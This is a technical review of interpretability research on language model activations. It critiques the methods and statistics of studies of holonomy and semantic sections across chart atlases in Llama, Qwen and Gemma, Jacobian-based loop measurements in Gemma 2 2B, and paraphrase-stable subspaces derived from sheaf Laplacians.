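| Qwen 2.5 3B, layer 16 | 1 (0–1) | 2 (1–2) | 5 (4–5) | 16 (16–17) | 24 (22–24) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 14 (13–18) | 4 (2–5) | 8 | 40 (40–47) | 66 (64–74) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 12 | 1 (0–1) | 0 | 5 | 17 (17–18) | 23 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, layer 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 21 | 23 |

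The fragile sections are mostly tiny, averaging 1.9 charts in Llama, 1.8 in Qwen and 2.4 in Gemma. Their few links match at least as closely as those of the larger sections, so "fragile" usually means that the search could not extend a direction beyond one or two charts. Either conflicts between routes or a shortage of usable links can cause this.

Tree-local sections provide little information about a model, because any vector can pass along a tree without a mismatch. The remaining sections, which are globalizable or twisted, number two in Llama, three in Qwen and 18 in Gemma.

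The global account predicts globalizable sections, because a feature with one fixed direction throughout the layer should come back unchanged round every loop. Gemma's large globalizable sections, which Javidnia treats as the best evidence for local features, therefore favour the local account only if their directions differ from chart to chart. Javidnia tried to show this with a separate test of cosine similarity. Twisted sections are more direct evidence against a global direction, but the search found only seven at layer 16 across the three models.

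### Thresholds and layers

The 27 combinations come from three values for each of three cut-offs: the maximum edge defect of a globalizable section (0.14, 0.16 or 0.18), its maximum loop defect (0.30, 0.35 or 0.40), and the overlap at which two sections count as duplicates (0.70, 0.75 or 0.80). Gemma has by far the most globalizable sections under every combination.

The single globalizable sections in the other models are less robust to stricter limits. At layer 16, the loop defect is 0.320 in Llama's section and 0.336 in Qwen's, so both fail when the loop limit is 0.30. Llama's layer-12 section has a loop defect of 0.252, but its edge defect of 0.153 exceeds the strictest edge limit.

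Javidnia did not vary the pruning limits, which set how far each direction spreads and also remove the strongest twists. The number of charts in the atlas could also affect the counts. In the atlases of Llama's layer 16, the largest connected group had 85 independent loops with 64 charts and 84 with 128, but only 23 with 256. A census of the 256-chart atlas would therefore include far fewer loops on which to find globalizable or twisted sections.

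Javidnia considers layer 16 the strongest of Llama's layers because it has both kinds of section with loops. But the one globalizable section at layer 12 is arguably better evidence than the one at layer 16, because it covers eight charts with eight independent loops, while the layer-16 section covers six charts with a single loop. The layer-12 direction therefore passed more tests, and it also returned closer to where it started.

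Layer 20 has no globalizable or twisted sections. Javidnia counted 85 loops in the atlas at that layer, one more than at layer 16, so a lack of loops doesn't explain this.

### The same results in degrees

The next table shows the defects as angles for the examples that Javidnia describes in detail. If a section has several loops, the angle comes from the mean defect.

| Model and layer | Type | Charts | Independent loops | Turn per link | Turn per loop |
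|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 16 | Globalizable | 6 | 1 | 7.8° | 18.4° |
| Llama, layer 16 | Twisted | 4 | 1 | 7.1° | 21.6° |
| Qwen, layer 16 | Globalizable | 9 | 1 | 6.3° | 19.4° |
| Qwen, layer 16 | Twisted | 9 | 2 | 7.0° | 22.8° |
| Gemma, layer 16 | Globalizable | 23 | 9 | 5.5° | 12.9° |
| Gemma, layer 16 | Globalizable | 21 | 8 | 5.5° | 12.3° |
| Gemma, layer 16 | Twisted | 14 | 4 | 6.1° | 22.9° |
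| Llama, layer 12 | Globalizable | 8 | 8 | 8.8° | 14.5° |

Llama's two sections at layer 16 are only 3 degrees apart, on either side of the 20-degree boundary between the types. Qwen's examples are also 3 degrees apart, so the type labels in these two models describe only a small difference. Gemma's examples are about 10 degrees apart, which is better evidence for two distinct types.

Sampling noise could account for a gap of 3 degrees. In the atlas paper, Javidnia resampled the activations for one well-determined Llama link. The shearing was 0.074 with 256 activations and 0.040 with 2,736. If the extra shearing is noise, fitting this link on 256 activations adds a random turn of about 7 degrees:

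1. Subtract the squares: 0.074² − 0.040² ≈ 0.0039, which leaves shearing of about 0.062 from noise alone.
2. Convert shearing to an average cosine: 1 − 2 × 0.062² ≈ 0.992.
3. The angle with that cosine is about 7 degrees.

Independent errors in many dimensions grow roughly with the square root of the number of links. Four such links would turn a direction by about 14 degrees, and six by about 17, even if the true transports closed perfectly. Llama's globalizable section has at most six links in its loop and turns by 18.4 degrees, so noise of this size could produce almost all of its loop defect. Its twisted section has at most four links and turns by 21.6 degrees, more than noise alone would typically produce. But links with larger overlaps are less noisy, so a section's label depends partly on how much data its links have.

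Gemma's two large globalizable sections are harder to dismiss as chance. Each covers more than 20 charts, and its direction returns to within about 13 degrees of where it started, on average over eight or nine loops. Unrelated rotations would almost never bring it back that closely. Something in Gemma's layer 16 keeps those directions consistent over a wide area, although it could be an uninteresting property, such as a word's position in the sentence.

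### What counts as one section?

The totals are hard to interpret because Javidnia's rule for merging duplicates compares the types, charts and summary statistics of two sections, but not their directions.

The problem is clearest in Qwen's largest tree-local section, which covers 15 charts and combines the results from 192 starting directions. The search started only from charts 0 to 15, and six of these (0, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15) belong to the section. Each starting chart supplied 32 axes, so the 192 directions (6 × 32) include every axis from every starting chart in the section.

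The 32 axes of a chart are at right angles to one another, so if one represented sentiment, the others would represent something else. The census still counts all 32 as a single object. These 15 charts probably form a separate group with no loops. Every starting direction would then spread over the whole group with no mismatch, and all the summary statistics would be the same. The mean edge defect was about 0.0000004, which is zero apart from rounding.

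Javidnia reasonably uses this section as an example of how weak tree-local evidence is. It also shows that counting sections is not the same as counting features. One could describe the 15-chart group as having one section, 32 independent ones, or infinitely many, since any combination of the 32 axes would work equally well.

The same thing happens on charts with loops. Llama's only twisted section combines three starting directions, axes 0, 7 and 8 of chart 15. The search may adjust a direction while averaging routes, but the pruning limit keeps it within about 14 degrees of its starting axis, so the three directions must be at least 61 degrees apart. One of Gemma's four twisted sections likewise combines two axes of chart 3 with one axis of chart 13.

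The rule can also make the opposite mistake of counting one section twice. Suppose the search finds the same direction twice, once on ten charts and once on six of those ten. The overlap is 6/10, below the required 0.75, so the census counts two sections even if their directions agree exactly on all six shared charts.

This matters most for Gemma. Its 14 globalizable sections cover an average of 12.5 charts each, or 175 in total, but the whole atlas has only 128, so the sections must share many charts. Some may be different directions on the same charts, and others may be the same direction found with a different boundary. The published totals are not enough to tell these cases apart, so the number of directions could be lower or higher than 14.

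Different directions on the same charts can behave differently. All 14 charts in Gemma's largest twisted example also belong to its 23-chart globalizable example. On these shared charts, one direction turns by about 13 degrees around a loop and another by about 23 degrees. Qwen's globalizable and twisted examples share eight of their nine charts and start from different axes of chart 14.

A better rule would compare the vectors by measuring the angle between two sections' directions in a chart they share. If they share no chart, one direction can first be carried along usable links to a chart of the other section. Sections would count as duplicates only if their directions agreed, regardless of their summary statistics. Alternatively, directions that pass the tests together could count as a subspace with a stated number of dimensions, which would be 32 for Qwen's tree.

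### Do sections identify features better than cosine similarity?

Javidnia tested whether a section's local directions could be recognised as the same feature without using the transports. The test takes every pair of charts within a section and treats their two directions as a true match. It then compares a rule that accepts a pair if both directions belong to the same section with one that accepts it if their cosine similarity exceeds 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7.

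As Javidnia acknowledges, every pair passes the first rule because the pairs come from the sections. Far fewer pass the second. In Gemma's globalizable sections, cosine similarity accepted 19.57% of 1,221 pairs at the lowest threshold and none at the highest.

| Sections at layer 16 | Pairs | Cosine above 0.3 | Cosine above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, globalizable | 15 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Llama, twisted | 6 | 33.3% | 16.7% |
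| Llama, tree-local | 16 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, globalizable | 36 | 25.0% | 0% |
| Qwen, twisted | 57 | 12.3% | 0% |
| Qwen, tree-local | 152 | 44.7% | 21.7% |
| Gemma, globalizable | 1,221 | 19.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma, twisted | 174 | 14.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemma, tree-local | 90 | 22.2% | 3.3% |
| Random directions with 32 coordinates | – | 9.0% | 0.3% |

(The last row is the expected result for unrelated directions, ignoring sign.)

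Javidnia concludes that sections recover the identity of a feature but cosine similarity does not. The comparison can't support this, because it contains no false matches. Calling every pair of directions in the model identical would also score 100%. A fair test would need pairs from different sections and evidence of identity from outside the search, such as labelled examples of a feature. Without labels, one could split the overlap activations in half, run the search on each half, and check whether both searches link the same directions.

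The low cosines could still be useful evidence that a section isn't one global vector. Whether they are depends on how Javidnia calculated them.

Each section consists of vectors in the coordinates of its charts, and Javidnia describes the test as comparing these local vectors directly. Taken literally, this means comparing lists of 32 coordinates whose axes differ from chart to chart, which is nearly meaningless. Suppose one chart lists its axes as east then north, and the next lists them as north then east. The same arrow pointing east has coordinates (1, 0) in the first chart and (0, 1) in the second, so the cosine between the two lists is 0.

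The alternative would be to multiply each local direction's coordinates by the chart's axes, which converts the direction back into the model's full activation space, and then take the cosine. The cosine between the two arrows in the example would then be 1.

The published values are easier to explain if the calculation used chart coordinates. Javidnia calls the cosines "signed", but the lowest value in each of 13 example sections is positive, even in one with 253 pairs and a mean of only 0.23. If the cosines had kept their signs, some of those pairs would almost certainly be negative, so the calculation probably ignored sign. Without signs, random directions in 32 chart coordinates have an average cosine of about 0.14. The averages for the twisted examples in Qwen and Gemma are only slightly higher, at 0.154, 0.157 and 0.156. In Gemma's full space of 2,304 dimensions, random directions would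 average about 0.017, and the published averages would be roughly nine times as high.

These figures do not settle whether the test used chart coordinates, since directions in the full space could have cosines of 0.15 for other reasons. But if it did, it mainly shows that PCA orients its axes differently in different charts, and the cosines above chance would come from leading axes that happen to line up.

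Even in the full space, a low cosine wouldn't rule out a global direction. Each chart keeps only 32 axes, so it may contain only part of the direction. For example, if the global direction is (1, 1, 1), and one chart keeps the first two axes while another keeps the last two, the local versions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Their cosine is 0.5, so a threshold of 0.7 would reject the pair, although both are parts of the same vector.

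A more informative test would compare each section with the best global alternative. For every section, one could search for the single full-space vector whose projections onto the charts come closest to the local directions, then measure the remaining mismatch. An even better test would use the local directions and the best single vector to predict a labelled property on new text. If the local directions predicted it better, that would be good evidence for the section.

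### Can the counts be compared between models?

The census covers one small model from each of three families. Javidnia used the same layer number and search settings for all three and concludes that the balance of section types depends on the model. Some of the difference between models could come from where Javidnia searched.

Layer 16 is 57% of the way through Llama, 44% through Qwen and 62% through Gemma. The closest match for Qwen is therefore Llama's layer 12, at 43%. The two censuses at that depth are almost the same:

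| | Globalizable | Twisted | Tree-local | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 12 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen, layer 16 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 |

Qwen's many tree-local sections, which Javidnia treats as a characteristic of that model, may therefore partly reflect relative depth. Relative depth can't explain Gemma's result in the same way, because Gemma's layer 16 falls, in relative depth, between Llama's layers 16 and 20, which have one globalizable section and none, respectively.

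The starting charts are another source of variation. The search used only the first 16 of 128 charts, and clusters are numbered arbitrarily, so chart 5 in one model doesn't correspond to chart 5 in another. In Qwen, six of the 16 starting charts happen to lie in the 15-chart tree, compared with about two expected from its size, so more than a third of Qwen's starting directions began where the search found no loops to test. In Gemma, nine starting charts lie within the two large globalizable examples, which have 17 independent loops between them.

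Starting from all 128 charts would remove this problem. It would require 4,096 starting directions per model, but the extra computation should be modest because the transports already exist and each is only a 32-by-32 matrix.

Mean holonomy doesn't explain Gemma's lead either. Llama and Gemma have almost the same mean holonomy in Javidnia's atlas paper and similar numbers of loops, yet the search found one globalizable section in Llama and 14 in Gemma. The mean covers all 32 directions in a chart, so it is a poor guide to how many of them close around loops. Gemma could have a few very stable directions that Llama lacks and still have the same average.

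Results from a single model also can't be generalized to its whole family. Grant and Wang used another loop measure and found large differences within the Llama family. They linked paraphrases within each layer, and linked each sentence to itself in the next layer, so that every pair of paraphrases formed a square across two layers. They then measured what share of the differences along the links failed to cancel around these squares. Over two layers, the share was 0.001 in Llama 3 8B, 0.036 in GPT-2 and 0.079 in Llama 2 7B, so Llama 2 was closer to GPT-2 than to Llama 3.

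Their results also depended heavily on the choice of layers. Qwen 2.5 7B was tied for the lowest share over two layers, at 0.0001, but had the highest share of the five models measured over 16 layers, at 0.096. This share is a different quantity from the number of sections, so these results don't contradict Javidnia's ranking, but they do suggest that a ranking based on one layer of one model per family may not hold for other layers or models.

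The three models in the census also differ in size, training data and vocabulary. Gemma is the smallest and has the most sections, but one model per family is not enough to tell whether size, family or something else is responsible. Separating these explanations would require measuring at least two sizes from each family at several matching depths.

### Missing controls and meanings

The census has no null control, and the random-axes control in Javidnia's atlas paper did not count sections. A simple control would be to replace each transport with a random rotation and repeat the search, which should still find tree-local sections but almost no globalizable or twisted ones. Gemma's 14 globalizable sections would probably be well above the number found this way.

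A stricter control would use artificial activations built from fixed global directions, the no-twist baseline that the atlas figures also need. Any twisted sections found in these data would be false alarms. The four found in Gemma would be no evidence of a twist if a similar artificial atlas usually produced four, but much more interesting if it usually produced none. The control would also show whether the global account predicts more or fewer globalizable sections than the search found.

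The census also doesn't identify what any section represents. Javidnia lists chart numbers and defects for the examples, but no meaning such as sentiment or tense. To find one, researchers could read the texts that score highest and lowest along the section's direction in each chart. If the section represents tense, its direction should separate past from present in every chart. Researchers could also steer the model with each chart's version of the direction and check whether the output changes in the same way. Javidnia lists such interventions as future work.

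The census also does not match sections between models. Llama and Qwen each have one globalizable section at layer 16, but the two could concern entirely different properties of the text. The result supports "shared" only in the weakest sense, that the same types of object occur in all three models, and globalizable sections disappear from two of them under stricter thresholds.

Later work has studied related questions but has not repeated the census. Grant and Wang study consistency between paraphrases, mostly using one set of axes for all sentences instead of a separate set for each chart. Richards measured holonomy in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using tiny loops around single activations. That experiment can't confirm or refute the 14 sections in the instruction-trained version, but its procedure would suit a replication. Richards fixed the hypothesis, thresholds and analysis before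 looking at the measurements, and allowed a verdict of "undefined" for comparisons that the data could not support. In a new census, tree-local sections would count as undefined.

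## Is path dependence stronger along meaningful directions?

If transporting a direction around a loop changes it, its local versions can't all form a single global direction. This matters for meaning only if the loop changes directions that represent something, not just directions the model hardly uses.

Holonomy may therefore differ between directions that carry meaning and arbitrary directions. It could be stronger along meaningful directions if features that adapt to context twist more, or weaker if training keeps the directions that later layers rely on unusually stable. Richards predicted more holonomy along active features in Gemma 2 2B but found less.

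### Loops of images

Richards took the idea from Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, who studied image classifiers. One was a small network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and another was ResNet-18, trained on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Their method has four steps:

1. Take a test image and find its 512 nearest training images. Fit PCA to these, and use the two leading axes to draw a circle of 12 slightly altered images around the original.
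2. For each step between neighbouring images on the circle, find the stored activations closest to the midpoint of the two images' activations.
3. Form one cloud of activations for the start of the step and one for the end, and find the rotation that best aligns them.
4. Multiply the 12 rotations and measure how far the product is from the identity.

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis reported that holonomy grew with the size of the circle. Across four training methods for ResNet-18, holonomy correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on images altered to mislead the network. The correlation was only 0.22 to 0.28 across individual training runs, after accounting for accuracy on ordinary images.

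However, the published algorithm can't detect path dependence. In step 3, both clouds contain the same activations with the same centre, so the rotation that best aligns them is always the identity. The matrix to factor in the Procrustes solution is XᵀX, which is symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, so its factors U and V are equal and UVᵀ = I. The exact holonomy is therefore 0 for every network and loop. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use this argument to prove that linear networks have no holonomy, but the proof doesn't use linearity. Their ICLR conference paper defines the clouds in the same way.

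The reported values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are about the size of rounding errors in ordinary single-precision arithmetic:

| Measurement | Holonomy, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, four ways of training | 3.0 to 4.7 |
| MNIST network, first hidden layer | 6.4 |
| MNIST network, second hidden layer | 28.6 |
| Network with its nonlinearities removed | 0.1 in the main text, 3.3 in the appendix |
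| Circle of almost no size | 0.4 in the main text, 2.0 in the appendix |

In another test, a circle of radius exactly 0 gave 3.1, while circles with five larger radii all gave about 2.4. A few results are much bigger, including 0.0003 for a convolutional network on MNIST. Rounding errors grow when a cloud has almost no spread in some directions, so differences between networks may reflect how flat their clouds are.

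Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say that the code matches the algorithm. If so, these experiments provide no evidence about path dependence in image classifiers. They also noted that PCA planes may not align with meaningful directions, and Richards set out to test planes that do.

### Measuring a turn with the Jacobian

Richards's method uses the model's Jacobian instead of aligning clouds of activations. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how a small change in a function's input changes its output. A transformer layer adds its result to its input vector, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the derivative of what the layer adds, as *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) explains. The layer is nonlinear, so the Jacobian differs slightly from one activation to the next.

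Richards changes the activation of a passage's last token after layer 12 and observes the result after layer 13, keeping the earlier text fixed. The measurement works as follows:

1. Choose two directions of length 1, d₁ and d₂, and make them the columns of a matrix D. Draw the circle c + ρ(cos 2πt · d₁ + sin 2πt · d₂) around a centre c. The radius ρ is 0.6% of the activation's length.
2. At each point i on the circle, compute JᵢD, which contains the effects on layer 13 of small steps along d₁ and d₂.
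3. To carry a direction from point i to the next point, find the combination of d₁ and d₂ there whose effect on layer 13 is most similar. The matrix (Jᵢ₊₁D)⁺JᵢD gives this combination, where ⁺ marks the least-squares inverse.
4. Multiply these matrices around the circle to get a 2-by-2 matrix T, and take the turn as θ = ½(T₂₁ − T₁₂).
5. Divide by the enclosed area as layer 13 would measure it, A = ρ²√det M, where M = (JD)ᵀJD. (This omits a constant factor of π.) The holonomy is H = |θ|/A.

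Suppose T₂₁ is 0.003, T₁₂ is −0.001, ρ is 0.1 and the layer doubles areas in the plane. Then θ is 0.002, A is 0.02 and H is 0.1. If the layer were linear, JD would be the same at every point, so each step would be the identity and H would be 0.

Dividing the turn by the enclosed area, which gives the curvature of the surface, makes circles of different sizes comparable. The arrow that travelled from the north pole to the equator and back turned by 90 degrees, or π/2 radians. On a globe of radius 1, its route encloses an area of π/2, so the turn per unit area is 1, as it is for any other loop on that globe. Because the turn depends on area, doubling the radius of a small loop should quadruple the turn. Richards checked this on eight loops and found that the turn grew with the radius to a power between 1.99 and 2.01.

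Jacobians can also measure loops that run across a text and up through the layers. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (Chang and Chang, 2025) proposes following a small change from one token to another through attention and then up a layer, and comparing the result with going up first and then across. Both routes end at the same token and layer, so the method needs no inverse. The paper presents the design without results. Richards reports knowing of no holonomy measurement inside a transformer language model before the Gemma experiment, but Javidnia had measured holonomy between clusters in Llama four months earlier.

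### Three kinds of plane

Richards used the last-token activations of 390 Wikipedia passages, each 64 tokens long. At each activation, an SAE supplied directions for two kinds of plane, and a third kind ignored the SAE:

- An active plane combines two features that the SAE finds in the activation, chosen as the strongest pair whose directions are not nearly parallel.
- A mixed plane combines one active feature with a randomly chosen inactive one.
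- A random plane combines two random directions.

The part of an activation that lies in the plane is usually longest for active planes, shorter for mixed planes and shortest for random ones. To stop this from affecting the comparison, Richards moved the centre of each circle so that this part had one of two standard lengths, 32.28 or 45.00, measured by its effect on layer 13. With three kinds of plane and two lengths, this gave 2,340 measurements.

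The standard lengths had to fall within the range that occurs naturally in each kind of plane. The ranges for active and mixed planes overlapped enough, but random planes had much smaller values. Richards followed a rule fixed in advance, comparing active with mixed planes and declaring the ranking of all three undefined.

This leaves out the comparison with random planes, which would best test whether meaning matters because only those planes have no connection to features. Active and mixed planes differ in whether the text uses both features, but an inactive feature may be just as meaningful as an active one, since the direction for "violin" still stands for violins when the text is about something else.

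### The prediction and its reversal

Richards predicted that active planes would have at least 25% more holonomy than mixed planes, which is a difference of at least 0.223 (log 1.25) on the analysis's logarithmic scale. The prediction would count as falsified if the whole 95% interval for the difference fell below 0.223, so a result of no difference could have falsified it.

The measured difference was negative:

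| Comparison | Log difference | 95% interval | Holonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active against mixed, main test | −0.294 | −0.440 to −0.149 | 26% less |
| Active against mixed, shorter length | −0.241 | −0.395 to −0.088 | 21% less |
| Active against mixed, longer length | −0.348 | −0.513 to −0.183 | 29% less |
| Active against mixed, combined model | −0.330 | −0.424 to −0.235 | 28% less |
| Longer against shorter length | −0.094 | −0.227 to 0.039 | 9% less |

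The main interval corresponds to a reduction of between 14% and 36%. Active planes clearly have less measured holonomy, but Richards's description of the difference as material is less certain, because the interval includes reductions smaller than 20% (a difference of −0.223).

The last row tests whether larger in-plane lengths increase holonomy. They didn't, so this simple explanation of the reversal fails.

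Random planes had 21% more holonomy than mixed planes at the shorter length and about the same at the longer one. Feature directions might therefore twist less than arbitrary ones, but the comparison is not fair because the activations had to move even further in random planes to reach the standard lengths.

### Explanations other than meaning

Richards leaves the cause open, but the choice of planes alone suggests two explanations. Active planes use the strongest available pair of features, and the model may respond more smoothly along strongly active directions. Active planes also contain two active features instead of one. Richards proposes comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair, which would keep the number of active features the same, and also proposes a comparison that matches the strength of the features.

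The circles may also lie where real activations never occur. Their centres were typically 10.6 radii from the original activation in active planes and 13.9 in mixed planes, or about 6% and 8% of the activation's length. In the most extreme mixed plane, the distance was 145 radii, or 87% of the activation's length. However, this distance and the circles' distance from the nearest real activations each explained less than 1% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes.

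Richards also adjusted the main test for the angle between each plane's directions and for how accurately the SAE rebuilt the points on the circle. This adjustment could not have changed the estimate. A least-squares fit always passes through the average of the data, and Richards evaluated the fit at the average values of both factors, which returns the plain average difference. Richards nevertheless treats the unchanged estimate, −0.29439 to five decimal places, as evidence that these two factors don't explain the result. The combined model is better evidence because it compares planes at equal values of both factors, and active planes still had 28% less holonomy.

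Shear is harder to rule out. The matrix T can stretch and skew directions as well as turn them. The overall distance of T from the identity explained 40% of the variation in the gap, but some of this relationship is automatic because the distance includes the turn. A separate measure of how unevenly the steps stretched directions explained 8%.

The formula for θ can also exaggerate a turn. It is exact only when d₁ and d₂ have equally large, perpendicular effects on layer 13. Suppose the effects are perpendicular but that of d₂ is twice as large. If the true turn is a small angle φ, T₂₁ is φ/2 and T₁₂ is −2φ, so θ is 1.25φ. In general,

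θ = φ · (M₁₁ + M₂₂) / (2√det M)

and the factor multiplying φ is never below 1. If inactive features have weaker or stronger effects on layer 13 than active ones, mixed planes could seem to have more holonomy even when the true turns are the same. Explaining the whole 26% this way would require one direction's effect to be about 2.2 times the other's in a typical mixed plane, and equal effects in active planes. That's a large imbalance for a single layer, so the formula probably accounts for only part of the gap, if any. One could check by describing T in axes that are perpendicular and equally long at layer 13, which gives φ directly.

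### How this bears on semantic sections

Richards and Javidnia both study what happens to directions on a loop, but otherwise their experiments have little in common:

| | Richards | Javidnia |
|---|---|---|
| What goes round the loop | Directions within one fixed plane | One direction, with its own version in each chart |
| The loop | A tiny circle around one point | A ring of overlapping charts |
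| Rule for carrying directions | Match the effect on the next layer | Apply a rotation fitted to shared activations |
| Result | Turn per unit of area | Total change after one trip |

Tiny circles and large loops of charts differ in scale, which alone prevents a direct inference from one to the other. On a paper cone, an arrow carried round a small loop on the side comes back unchanged, as on flat paper, but an arrow carried round the tip comes back turned. Active features could likewise have little holonomy in tiny circles and still fail to close round large loops of charts. A small turn per unit of area can also add up to a large turn over a wide region.

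Richards also keeps d₁ and d₂ the same at every point of the circle, so the experiment can show that the layer responds differently from point to point, but not that a feature's direction changes with context. The rule for carrying directions depends on layer 13, so measuring the effect at a later layer could give a different result for the same plane.

The reversal is therefore evidence against a simple rule that holonomy is stronger where meaning is concentrated. It isn't evidence against semantic sections, which require only that some features have directions that vary between charts. If a feature has little holonomy, its local directions would be easier to join into a single section, so the result is at least compatible with globalizable sections.

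A closer test would use the atlas itself. Researchers could fit directions for labelled features, such as tense or sentiment, in charts that belong to loops, then transport these and random directions from the same charts around the loops. Both sets would be subject to the same transports and noise, so a difference in loop defects would show whether meaningful directions twist more or less than random ones.

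## What stays the same in an activation when a sentence is rephrased?

"The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "Paris is home to the Eiffel Tower" state the same fact, but a model computes different activations for them. If some directions represent the fact and others the wording, rephrasing should change the activation mainly along the wording directions. Grant and Wang use this idea to split activation space without labelling any individual feature. Their method needs only pairs of sentences with the same meaning, not loops of charts.

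Features found by other methods may change when a sentence is rephrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring dictionary entries for each input. A small change in scores after rephrasing can therefore switch an entry on or off. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) proposes that paraphrases cluster in stable zones of activation space, and treats an activation's projection onto a semantic subspace as the part that stays stable.

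### Measuring disagreement

In a paraphrase graph, each node is a sentence and each edge joins two sentences with the same meaning. The vector h at a node is the average of the sentence's token activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

A cellular sheaf assigns a vector space to every node and edge of a graph, along with linear maps, called restriction maps, from each node's space to the spaces of the edges that touch it. This allows two neighbouring nodes to be compared in the space of their shared edge. Grant and Wang use the same restriction map, Pᵀ, for every node. The columns of P are the 128 leading PCA axes of the paired activations, so Pᵀ turns an activation into k = 128 coordinates.

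The disagreement operator, or coboundary, subtracts the coordinates of one sentence from those of its paraphrase:

Δ = Pᵀ(h₁ − h₂)

Averaging over all N pairs gives a k-by-k matrix:

L = (1/N) · Σ ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ

For any unit vector w, wᵀLw is the average squared difference between paraphrases along w. Rephrasing therefore changes activations least along the eigenvectors of L with the lowest eigenvalues and most along those with the highest. The 20 eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues span the stable subspace, and the 20 with the highest span the variable subspace.

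### An example with two pairs

Suppose activations have two entries and P leaves them unchanged. One pair of sentences is about Paris and the other about Berlin:

| Sentence | Activation | First entry minus second | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, wording 1 | (7, 2) | 5 | 9 |
| Paris, wording 2 | (4, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| Berlin, wording 1 | (3, 8) | −5 | 11 |
| Berlin, wording 2 | (2, 5) | −3 | 7 |

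The differences within the pairs are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so L has 5s on the diagonal and 3s off it. Its eigenvectors are (0.71, −0.71), with eigenvalue 2, and (0.71, 0.71), with eigenvalue 8. The first is the stable direction and corresponds to the column of differences, which is positive for Paris and negative for Berlin. The second is the variable direction and corresponds to the column of sums, where the two facts overlap.

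The stable direction separates the facts in this example, but L does not require it to. A third entry equal to 7 for every sentence would be perfectly stable and carry no information. The method also finds a subspace rather than individual features. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) points out that many different sets of axes can describe the subspace in which meaning varies, and looks for sparse directions that could serve as those axes.

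### The sheaf reduces to a covariance

On a single layer, the calculation needs no sheaf theory. Grant and Wang prove that

L = PᵀC_W P

where C_W is the covariance of the differences within pairs. This holds whenever all the sentences share one P and the edges apply no further rotation.

Grant and Wang call the stable subspace H⁰ and the variable directions H¹, after two objects in cohomology, the branch of mathematics that measures when local data fail to fit together. In cohomology, H¹ consists of patterns of edge values that no choice of node values could produce. A graph of separate pairs has no such patterns, because assigning zero to one sentence and a suitable vector to the other can produce any disagreement on the edge between them. The variable directions are therefore not a cohomology class, and Grant and Wang describe the name as a mnemonic for high disagreement.

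### Finding facts with 20 directions

To test whether the stable subspace contains facts, Grant and Wang took 500 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that words each fact in several ways. They fitted the subspace on 350 facts and tested it on the other 150. They represented each fact by the average of its paraphrases and matched each test sentence to the nearest fact. The candidates all concerned the same relation, such as capital cities, so recognising the topic was not enough to find the right fact.

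The table gives the percentage of sentences matched to the right fact. LEACE is a method for erasing a concept from activations. The last two columns show variants that keep 20 stable directions, one found using a random P and the other by fitting on paraphrases from news articles.

| Model | Whole activation | After LEACE | 20 stable directions | 20 random directions | Stable, random P | Stable, from news |
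|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 85.3 | 39.1 | 77.1 | 55.1 |
| Phi-2 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 87.1 | 55.1 | 73.0 | 57.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 77.7 | 87.1 | 59.2 | 80.6 | 57.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 81.3 | 81.3 | 82.8 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 64.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 49.4 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 61.4 | 47.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 54.4 | 77.9 | 43.5 | 69.2 | 48.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.2 | 68.2 | 80.4 | 50.7 | 76.3 | 60.5 |
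| Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 72.7 | 88.0 | 55.9 | 80.0 | 56.9 |
| Mean | 64.5 | 64.5 | 81.6 | 51.2 | 74.2 | 55.9 |

Twenty stable directions score higher than the whole activation on all eight models, by an average of 17.1 points. The average gain is 9.7 points with a random P, and 13.0 points with no P, using the 20 eigenvectors of C_W with the lowest eigenvalues. The choice of P therefore matters less than removing the directions that vary between paraphrases.

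The result without P suggests that the particular 20 directions are not special. The 350 training facts have at most seven paraphrases each, so they give at most 2,100 differences between neighbouring paraphrases. All the models except GPT-2 have more dimensions than that, so hundreds or thousands of directions have no measured variation. The 20 chosen from these are arbitrary but still work well.

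Tests on four models that varied the number of directions kept support the same conclusion. Accuracy was 35–53% with all 128 coordinates and 85–88% without the 48 most variable. A useful further control would keep the 20 PCA axes with the least overall variance, which can be found without paraphrases. If these axes did equally well, the paraphrase graph would be unnecessary for this task.

Grant and Wang describe the method as label-free, although it uses pairs of sentences already known to express the same fact. Two standard methods that use fact labels averaged 83.7% and 83.3%, slightly better than the stable subspace. Sentence encoders trained on large numbers of paraphrases reached 97.5% and 99.1%.

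Connecting all the paraphrases of a fact in a ring raised accuracy by another 6.5 points on average. An open path with the same number of edges did about as well, so the gain didn't come from closing the loop. The paper describes the original graph as a chain through each fact's paraphrases, which would already connect them all. The gain makes more sense if the original graph contained separate pairs.

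The stable directions depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. When they came from news paraphrases, accuracy fell below that of the whole activation on every model except GPT-2. Paraphrases with swapped words and paraphrased questions gave similar averages, 59.8% and 57.1%. Even a random P averages 74.2%, so the drop probably comes from finding the stable directions with the wrong kind of sentence.

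In another test, with 60 facts from all relations as candidates, 20 directions did better than the whole activation on GPT-2 and Qwen but worse on the other four models. Mistral's score fell from 100% with the whole activation to 80.7% with 20 directions.

Translation pairs gave mixed results on Llama 3 8B. Searching with only the stable directions found the right French sentence for an English one 78% of the time, compared with 59% for the whole activation. From French to English, the whole activation did better, at 82% compared with 76%.

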